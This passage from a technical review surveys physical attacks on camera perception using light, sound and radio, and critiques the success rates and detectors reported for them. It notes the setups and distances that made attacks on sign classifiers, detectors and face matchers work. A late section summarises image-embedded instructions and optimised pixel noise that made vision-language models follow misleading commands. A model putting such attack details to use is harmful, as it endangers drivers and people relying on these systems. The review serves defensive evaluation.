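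PercepGuard cannot detect most attacks on road signs. A stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still by the road, so their bounding boxes move in the same way, and the simulated data treat all traffic signs as one class. Hiding attacks leave no object to check. PercepGuard could detect some creation attacks, such as a stop sign that travels with the truck in front, and did so in the road test.

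In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) describe the same group's later detector, which validates an object using estimates of its components. They report that adaptive attacks on the detector needed perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

### Pixels that light cannot reach

Radio interference can be detected in a way that light attacks can't, because it also affects parts of the sensor that are shielded from light. Many sensors have *optically black pixels* along the edge, which are ordinary pixels under an opaque cover. The camera uses them to measure the reading that heat and electronic noise produce without any light. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang and colleagues use these pixels to detect attacks, since a voltage from a radio transmitter can change their readings even though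 light from the scene can't reach them.

The simplest version raises an alarm if any black pixel exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues got their most consistent results from the standard deviation of the black pixels, which measures how much the readings vary. On one sensor, it averaged 1.5 in clean pictures and 40.4 under attack. They tested four sensors. The last column converts the equal error rates into false alarms at 30 frames a second.

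| Sensor | AUC | Equal error rate | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 0.996 | 2.7% | 49 |
| IMX219 | 0.980 | 4.2% | 76 |
| IMX708 | 0.992 | 0.9% | 16 |
| IMX378 | 0.991 | 1.2% | 22 |

The check takes 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so it is fast enough for live video. A neural network that Zhang and colleagues tried for comparison was too slow, taking 100 to 200 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor.

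These error rates seem too high for the detector to work alone, but Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can exploit them for long. An attacker would have to get past the detector 30 times to stay undetected for a second, and they put the probability of that at 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. They apply the same calculation to 30 false alarms in a row. The calculation holds only if errors are independent from frame to frame, and they probably aren't. The disturbance was weaker at some frequencies and antenna angles, so misses are likely to cluster at those settings, and an attacker who found one could keep using it.

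Zhang and colleagues varied the frequency, power, distance, cable length and temperature, and found little sign that an attack could change the picture without disturbing the black pixels. Below 2 watts, the stripes were barely noticeable but the black pixels still reacted. At 20 centimetres, both effects disappeared. These results are encouraging, but the team didn't search for an attack that evades the detector, and they acknowledge having no method for finding the weakest attack that works. An attacker with exact timing might avoid detection by transmitting only while the camera reads the uncovered pixels of each row. The researchers expect this to fail because the rows' exposures overlap, so a burst aimed at one row also reaches the black pixels of the next.

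The researchers covered part of the ordinary picture area with opaque material because their sensors don't give users access to the black pixels. Using the black pixels themselves would require a manufacturer to build the check into the camera or release the pixel readings. The method may also not work on CCD cameras, where an attacker can target individual pixels and avoid the covered ones.

### Comparing the picture with motion sensors

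Another possible check, for sound attacks on stabilisers, is to compare the gyroscope's readings with the picture. When a camera turns, everything in the picture shifts by an amount that software can predict from the rotation. If the gyroscope reports a turn that the picture doesn't show, or the other way round, one of them is wrong.

This check is difficult because the attack targets the gyroscope itself. When Li and colleagues turned a drone's gimbal with sound, the picture showed a genuine movement, but the gyroscope that should have confirmed it was unreliable. A mismatch between the picture and the gyroscope can show that something is wrong, but not which of the two to trust. A second motion sensor with a different resonant frequency could show which is correct, unless the attacker plays a tone at each frequency.

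Fast vibration is harder to detect. The sound used in TPatch makes the false reading complete one cycle within each exposure, so the picture blurs but may hardly shift between frames. A program that compares only these shifts would then miss the attack. It could also raise false alarms when a passing lorry fills the view and makes the whole picture seem to move. The check offers no protection against ghosts, projections or infrared spots, because they leave the scene's apparent motion largely unchanged.

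### Cross-checks with other cameras and lidar

A second camera is most useful when the attack enters through one lens. A ghost's position depends on the lens and the direction of the light, so another camera would record it elsewhere or not at all. A laser aimed at one camera may miss the other. A flickering lamp that lights a sign produces stripes in the pictures from all rolling-shutter cameras, but at different heights unless the cameras start their frames together.

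Comparing cameras does not reveal an attack when the false image is part of the scene. Two cameras facing a sign with a SLAP pattern both record the pattern, and two cameras without infrared-cut filters both record an infrared spot. The method also cannot work where only one camera covers the view, as with a telephoto camera for distant signs. Man and colleagues mention an existing method that detects blinding by comparing several cameras, and consider it vulnerable to attacks that leave a usable picture.

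Lidar measures distance and shape, so it should show that a projected pedestrian isn't a solid object, and it should detect a car that blur has hidden from the camera. But it can't tell whether a speed limit sign has been changed from 80 to 20, because the sign's size, shape and position stay the same.

The sensors also have to be synchronised. An object travelling at 100 km/h moves almost three metres in a tenth of a second, so a delay of that length between sensors can make two correct measurements appear to conflict.

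Sensor fusion relies on the assumption that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. *SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, a project presentation, describes work that challenges this assumption with an object shaped so that both camera and lidar are meant to miss it. This isn't a remote attack, because the object has to be in the road. A remote attacker would have to combine, for example, a projector with a device that deceives the lidar, and keep their effects consistent.

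A car that reliably detects a conflict between its sensors must still decide how to respond. If it brakes for objects that only the camera detects, as Nassi and colleagues suspect the Tesla did, a phantom can still make it brake. Requiring two sensors to agree before braking would let an attacker hide a real object by deceiving either one.

### Attacks built to evade, and harmless pictures that look like attacks

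A detector tested only on known attacks may have learned to recognise features of the experimental setup instead of the attacks themselves. The attacked pictures often come from one lamp, one room and one method of calculation, and any of these can leave a trace that the next attacker avoids. In a comparison by Man and colleagues, a detector that looks for unusual activity inside a classifier failed to flag attacks that used ordinary pictures of people and signs displayed on a car, because nobody had optimised the pictures to fool the classifier.

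Zhang and colleagues trained a network that separated attacked from clean pictures perfectly, even using ordinary pixels. But the 9,000 strips in the data came from only 90 pictures, and the paper doesn't say whether strips from the same picture were kept together when the data was split into training and test sets. The network may have succeeded partly by recognising the pictures. The researchers also warn that ordinary pixels change with the scene, which could cause false alarms elsewhere.

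In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker has access to the detector, its threshold and any rule about consecutive alarms, and tries to evade detection as well as achieve the attack's original aim, as in L_ST. The evaluation should report how often the attack does both, because having to evade detection can weaken it. With 60 × 60 patches, wrong labels fell from 92.9% to 87.6% once the attacker also had to deceive PercepGuard. A failed adaptive attack is only limited evidence that a detector is robust, since a better search might succeed. Man and colleagues fixed both weights at 100 instead of tuning them for each object, so their figures may understate what an attacker who tuned them could do.

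The clean examples in a test set should be chosen as carefully as the attacks. If they are all sharp, evenly lit pictures, a detector can score well by raising an alarm at anything unusual. The hardest harmless pictures contain the same physical effects as the attack. For a ghost detector, these are pictures with lens flare from the sun or headlights. Ma and Aelterman treat such flare as an ordinary problem for object detection in *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*. For sound attacks, they are pictures blurred by potholes, fast turns or long exposures at night. For stripes, they are pictures taken under mains lamps and LED traffic lights, and the 4,000 flickering pictures in BurstDeflicker could serve as a start. The test set for an infrared attack detector should include pictures with purple fringes and brightly lit night streets, and the one for an interference detector should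 include pictures taken while ordinary phones and radios operate near the camera.

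## Comparing the success rates of different studies

Nearly every attack in the earlier sections has one published success rate near 100% and another far lower. The table compares eleven studies, using only results from captured images. Its column of independent cases counts places, objects, people or separate trials instead of frames, because successive frames of a recording are nearly identical.

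| Study and signal | Knowledge of the model | Attacker's equipment | Target | Unit counted | Independent cases | Distance | Light and motion | Worst and best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues, lens ghosts | white-box | projector aimed at the lens | small sign classifier, Inception v3 | image | one laboratory, one road junction; six photographs for Inception v3 | projector to camera, 1–5 m | 30–40,000 lux, no motion | 0% at noon, 100% indoors at 1 m |
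| Lovisotto and colleagues, projection onto a sign | white-box | projector 2 m from the sign | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, two small sign classifiers | frame | one room, one road | camera to sign, 1–18 m | 120–600 lux, up to 15 km/h | 0.4%, 100% |
| *VIPA*, projection onto objects | white-box | projector aimed at the object | ViT, ConvNeXt v2, Inception v3 | photograph, per classifier and colour limit | eight scenes | camera to object, about 0.7 m | room light, no motion | 32% targeted, 91% untargeted |
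| Sayles and colleagues, flickering room light | white-box | control of the lamps | ResNet-101 | photograph | one mug in the main test | camera to object, varied | indoors, no motion | 0% at long exposures, about 94% at short ones |
| Guo and colleagues, flickering light on a sign | white-box and black-box | lamps at the sign, sensor on the camera's power wire | eight-layer sign classifier | frame | one road, several drives | camera to sign, 10–32 m | partly cloudy day, about 10 km/h | 57% in the worst targeted drive, 97% in the best |
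| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared lamp | black-box | lamp 2 m from the sign | sign-recognition models | pattern or frame | ten patterns per goal | camera to sign, up to 30 m | about 1,000 lux, up to 30 km/h | 80%, 100% |
| Kühr and colleagues, infrared display | black-box | display fixed to the sign | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt small | frame | two signs in a few places | camera to sign, up to 30 m | indoors and at night, up to 10 km/h | 0.2%, 100% |
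| Ji and colleagues, ultrasound | black-box | loudspeaker in the car | Faster R-CNN | frame | 12 videos in four places | speaker to camera, 10 cm | streets and a tunnel, 20–30 km/h | 15%, 100% |
| Banshee, sound on a drone's gimbal | black-box in flight | speaker near the gimbal or vibrating device on it | five research trackers, the drone's own tracker | trial | ten trials per setting | speaker to gimbal, 10 cm | test bench and flight | 60%, 100% |
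| Jiang and colleagues, radio waves | black-box | transmitter beside the camera | YOLO v3, v4 and v5, Faster R-CNN | picture | 100 photographs, three cameras | antenna to camera, centimetres | photographs on a screen, no motion | 17%, 99% |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka, radio waves | black-box | wire loop around the phone | seven face matchers | pair of frames | 50 people | loop to phone, 0–3 cm | photographs on a screen, no motion | 0%, 100% |

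The highest success rate is above 90% in every row, and the lowest is 32% or lower in eight of the eleven. Light level, distance, target label and model therefore matter more than the choice of signal. A narrow range may only reflect the conditions the researchers chose, so it doesn't prove that an attack is reliable. Zimmer and colleagues' captured rates are all about 80% or higher, but they come from tests at about 1,000 lux. At 4,000 lux, the same attack made the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign in only 15% of emulated attempts.

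The distances are not comparable either. In the GhostStripe row, 32 metres is the distance between the car and the sign, and the lamps stood at the sign. In the ultrasound row, 10 centimetres is the distance between the loudspeaker and the camera. Most of the equipment in the table was within a few metres of the lens or the object it acted on. The longest range from earlier sections is 25 metres, where an infrared laser still changed the classifier's label for a speed limit sign.

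### Four rates of about 43%

Four of these studies report a captured rate between 42% and 44%, and each figure describes something different.

Man and colleagues' 42.9% is the success rate of attempts at night to make a classifier assign one chosen label to a sign. If it combines three labels that always worked with four that never did, an attacker who would accept any of those three would always succeed. Ji and colleagues' 43.7% is the share of video frames in which a detector reported a non-existent object of one chosen class, averaged over four places with rates from 17% to 76%. Jiang and colleagues' 42.4% is the share of pictures in which at least one object got any wrong label. Lovisotto and colleagues' 43.7% is the share of frames in which a classifier missed a stop sign at 440 lux.

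A simple correction separates an attack's effect from errors that would have occurred anyway. Suppose the model fails on a share e of the inputs without the attack and still fails on them under attack. If the attack causes errors on a share s of the remaining inputs, the measured rate is

r = e + (1 − e) · s, so s = (r − e) / (1 − e).

For Lovisotto and colleagues' classifier, r is 43.7%. If e is the 41.1% of frames it missed under a pattern made for another network, s is about 4%. For the printed patch that seemed to hide a stop sign from YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames, e is 66.4% and s is 14%. The untargeted rate of 74.9% in *VIPA* would fall to 72% if the classifiers misread 10% of the views without the attack, and to 64% if they misread 30%.

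Researchers can also measure s directly by excluding the inputs that the model already misclassifies without an attack. Guo and colleagues did not need to do this, because their classifier was right on every clean frame from their own road and laboratory tests, which made e zero, although it was right on only 95.35% of a standard test set.

### Emulated rates quoted as results

Published comparisons sometimes mix emulated and captured figures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka give success rates of up to 46.2% for the sound attack in *Poltergeist* and up to 99% for Sayles and colleagues' flickering light. Both figures are emulated. The 46.2% is the highest average for creating an object of a chosen class, and it comes from Apollo's detector, which doesn't report the two hardest classes, traffic lights and stop signs. In captured tests, the sound hid objects in 98.3% of frames, while the light produced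 its chosen label in 72% to 84% of photographs. A reader of Fitzsimmons and Czajka's summary would conclude that sound is about half as effective as light, although the figures describe attacks with different goals.

Emulation can also leave out a condition that strongly affects the success rate. In software, Guo and colleagues' untargeted signal caused a wrong label at 87.2% of the possible stripe positions. On the road, it did so in an average of 81.5% of frames with timing control and 54.5% without it. The software test used single pictures, so it didn't measure the effect of stripes drifting between frames.

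The choice of threshold can change a success rate just as much. Fitzsimmons and Czajka measured how often an attacked face passed as a different person. Under the same interference, the rate for the matcher VGG-Face was 14% when the threshold accepted 0.1% of pairs of different people, 30% when it accepted 1%, and 96% when it accepted 5%. At the 5% threshold, a face would match at least one of 49 other people by chance about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁹), if the comparisons were independent. Some matchers scored 0% at that threshold, so a face probably had to meet a further condition to be counted. Without the same measurement for clean faces, the 96% is weak evidence that the interference helps anyone pass as someone else.

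### From frames to drives

A success rate per frame is hard to convert into a success rate per drive, especially if the car remembers signs it has detected. Guo and colleagues come closest to providing both because they show how results varied between drives. In about half of the drives with the untargeted attack, at least 89.5% of frames had a wrong label. In about two thirds of them, the most frequent wrong label appeared in less than 56.6% of frames, which was the share for the chosen label in the least successful targeted drive. An average of about 50% does not show this variation.

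They also measured how much the labels changed within windows of 1.5 seconds, the period over which Baidu's Apollo decides the colour of a traffic light. Their measure is the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of frames in the window with label i. It is zero if every frame has the same label. Stripes without timing control averaged 2.55. With logarithms to base 2, that is the entropy of about six equally frequent labels, which would be a poor basis for any decision by the car. The average in the targeted drives was at most 1.28, or between two and three labels.

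### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p and that n independent attempts all succeed. The chance of this is pⁿ. The lowest p that still gives it a 5% chance is the one-sided 95% lower bound,

p = 0.05^(1/n).

Man and colleagues' test with the Ring camera had 60 successes in 60 attempts. If all 60 attempts were independent, the lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 95%. But the attempts reused six photographs, with ten patterns for each. If only the photographs are independent, the bound is about 61%. Two of the six show sunglasses, and if only the five kinds of object are independent, the bound falls to about 55%. The right bound is probably between 55% and 95%, since different patterns add some information. It applies only to photographs like these six, which the researchers did not draw at random from what a home camera records.

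The next table applies the formula to other numbers of attempts.

| Independent attempts, all successful | Where the number occurs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | places in the ultrasound test | 47% |
| 6 | photographs in the Ring test | 61% |
| 10 | infrared patterns for one goal | 74% |
| 12 | videos in the ultrasound test | 78% |
| 60 | attempts in the Ring test | 95% |
| 1,800 | frames in the ultrasound test | 99.8% |

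Ji and colleagues' 1,800 frames would support a lower bound of 99.8% on the success rate only if every frame had been a success and independent of the others. With 12 independent videos, the highest possible lower bound is 78%. For each of the three goals, which had only four videos, it is 47%.

Most of the videos were not perfect, so their averages need a different calculation. The creation attack succeeded in 43.7% of 600 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 4 percentage points. But the rates in the four places were 17.1%, 75.7%, 43.9% and 37.9%. Treating these four values as the sample gives a standard error of 12 points and, with so few values, a margin of 39 points, so the average in new places could be anywhere from 5% to 82%. An average of n independent yes-or-no results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to the square of that standard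 error gives an n of about 17, which means the 600 frames estimate the average about as precisely as 17 independent frames would.

The hiding attack's success rate is more certain because the attack worked in at least 95% of frames in all four places. Its margin, calculated the same way, is less than 4 points, though four places are too few to reveal an occasional failure.

A published margin of error can also leave out the variation between people. Fitzsimmons and Czajka repeatedly drew half of the frames from each person's clip and reported how much the results changed. For the commercial matcher VeriLook, they give an error rate of 22.0% ± 0.0. The margin is zero because VeriLook failed in either all or none of a person's frames, so drawing different frames could not change the result. The independent cases are the 50 people, of whom 11 were affected, which gives an exact 95% confidence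 interval of about 12% to 36%.

Small samples are less of a problem when the cases are independent. Banshee succeeded in six of ten flights, which gives a lower bound of about 30% on its success rate. That is well below the observed 60%, but it applies to the event of interest, a drone following the wrong person.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

Many of the targets in the table are old. Inception v3 dates from 2015 and YOLOv3 from 2018, and the sign classifiers are far smaller than current networks.

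Attacks succeeded more often against newer detectors in two studies, but this may be because newer detectors report more objects. In Ji and colleagues' emulated tests on one set of 200 photographs, the attack created at least one false object in 69.5% of pictures with YOLO V3, 93.0% with V4 and 97.5% with V5. Jiang and colleagues' captured rates for radio interference rise in the same order, from 82.7% to 85.7% and 93.4%. On the clean photographs, V3 found 741 relevant objects, V4 1,531 and V5 1,708. A detector that reports more objects has more results that can change, and in Jiang and colleagues' test a single change counted as a success. Success rates per object would show whether the newer versions are less robust.

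Physical tests from 2025 and 2026 include more recent models, with mixed results. Two of the three classifiers in *VIPA*, ViT and ConvNeXt v2, are newer than Inception v3, but the attacker had the parameters of all three classifiers. At 20 metres, Kühr and colleagues' infrared circle misled most of the ten models it was not designed for, but at 5 metres it hardly affected them. Audible sound had little effect on YOLO11.

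The clearest comparison is between two face matchers that Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested with the same signal. DINOv3, the newest they tested, failed completely, while antelopev2, released a year earlier, made no errors. Both are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small squares, so a model's age and general design don't predict how it will respond. Training may matter more, because antelopev2 learned to tell faces apart, whereas DINOv3 learned general features from unlabelled pictures.

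The table contains no *vision-language models*, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture or plan actions. Attacks that show these models printed text are a different subject, because the camera records the text and the model reads it correctly, but the model then wrongly follows it as an instruction. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) placed written instructions in pictures for seven vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the models detected the text in over 80% of cases but seldom acted on it. An image editor based on GPT-4o followed misleading instructions in 7.8% of cases, and in 28.7% with the most effective wording. These rates measure how models respond to written instructions, so they can't replace tests with light, sound or radio waves.

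In another experiment, Chang and colleagues used the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL to calculate faint pixel noise that would make the model carry out a misleading instruction. The noise worked in 94% of cases on that model, but in only 3% on InternVL3 and 1% on GPT-4o. A version designed to survive image compression reached 14% on InternVL3 and 0% on GPT-4o. This noise was emulated and finer than anything a projector can put on a distant sign, so the results are only indirect evidence about projection attacks. Still, they give reason to doubt that a projected pattern calculated for one network would control an unknown vision-language model. Blur, glare and missing rows may transfer better between models, but how well vision-language models cope with them has to be measured.

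### Existing standards and shared recordings

In their reviews, Khan, Zhang, Xiao and their colleagues report that many studies do not go beyond emulation or a single component, and that manufacturers test sensors mainly within their design range. A common standard would have to close these gaps.

Face recognition systems are conventionally compared by their rejection rate at a fixed rate of false acceptance. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report this rate with and without interference, so readers can subtract the matcher's ordinary errors. An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers *presentation attacks*, in which someone shows the sensor a mask or a photograph. Its measures are for detecting such fakes and don't fit interference with the camera itself. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest adding radio attacks to future versions of the standard, or to the FIDO Alliance's certification programme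 for face verification.

They also offer recordings of all 50 faces with and without the interference. Like Zimmer and colleagues' paired infrared photographs, these allow others to test a new model against the same attack. But each recording reflects only one camera's exposure and one attacker's choices, so a model that passes may still fail against a signal designed to fool that model. A comparable benchmark for road signs would need recordings of a car's complete approach to a sign instead of single pictures. It would also need to alternate drives with and without the attack, so that changes in daylight affect both equally.

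### What a study should report

- Captured and emulated rates for the same attack, side by side. For ghosts at one metre, without knowledge of the classifier, the two differed by 57 percentage points.
- The number of successes and attempts, and what counts as one attempt. Most of the percentages for the ultrasound videos don't fit the stated number of frames, and the infrared results switch from patterns to frames when the car starts to move.
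- The number of independent scenes or people, the rate for each, and a margin of error calculated from them. The Ring camera's 100% comes from six photographs, and VeriLook's margin of zero comes from redrawing frames of the same people.
- The error rate without the attack and with a pattern not designed for the model. At 440 lux, patterns made for other networks hid the stop sign from one classifier almost as often as its own pattern did.
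- The rate for each target label. The 42.9% for ghosts at night may combine labels that always worked with labels that never did.
- The conditions under which the attack fails, and the average as well as the best run. Ghosts failed completely at noon, and the rate in GhostStripe's best untargeted drive was nearly double the average.
- The distance from the equipment to the camera and from the camera to the object. A single column of distances would make an attack from 10 centimetres look comparable to one with lamps at a sign 32 metres away.
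- Results for one unchanged signal on several models, including recent ones. The same radio interference caused no errors in two face matchers and complete failure in a third.
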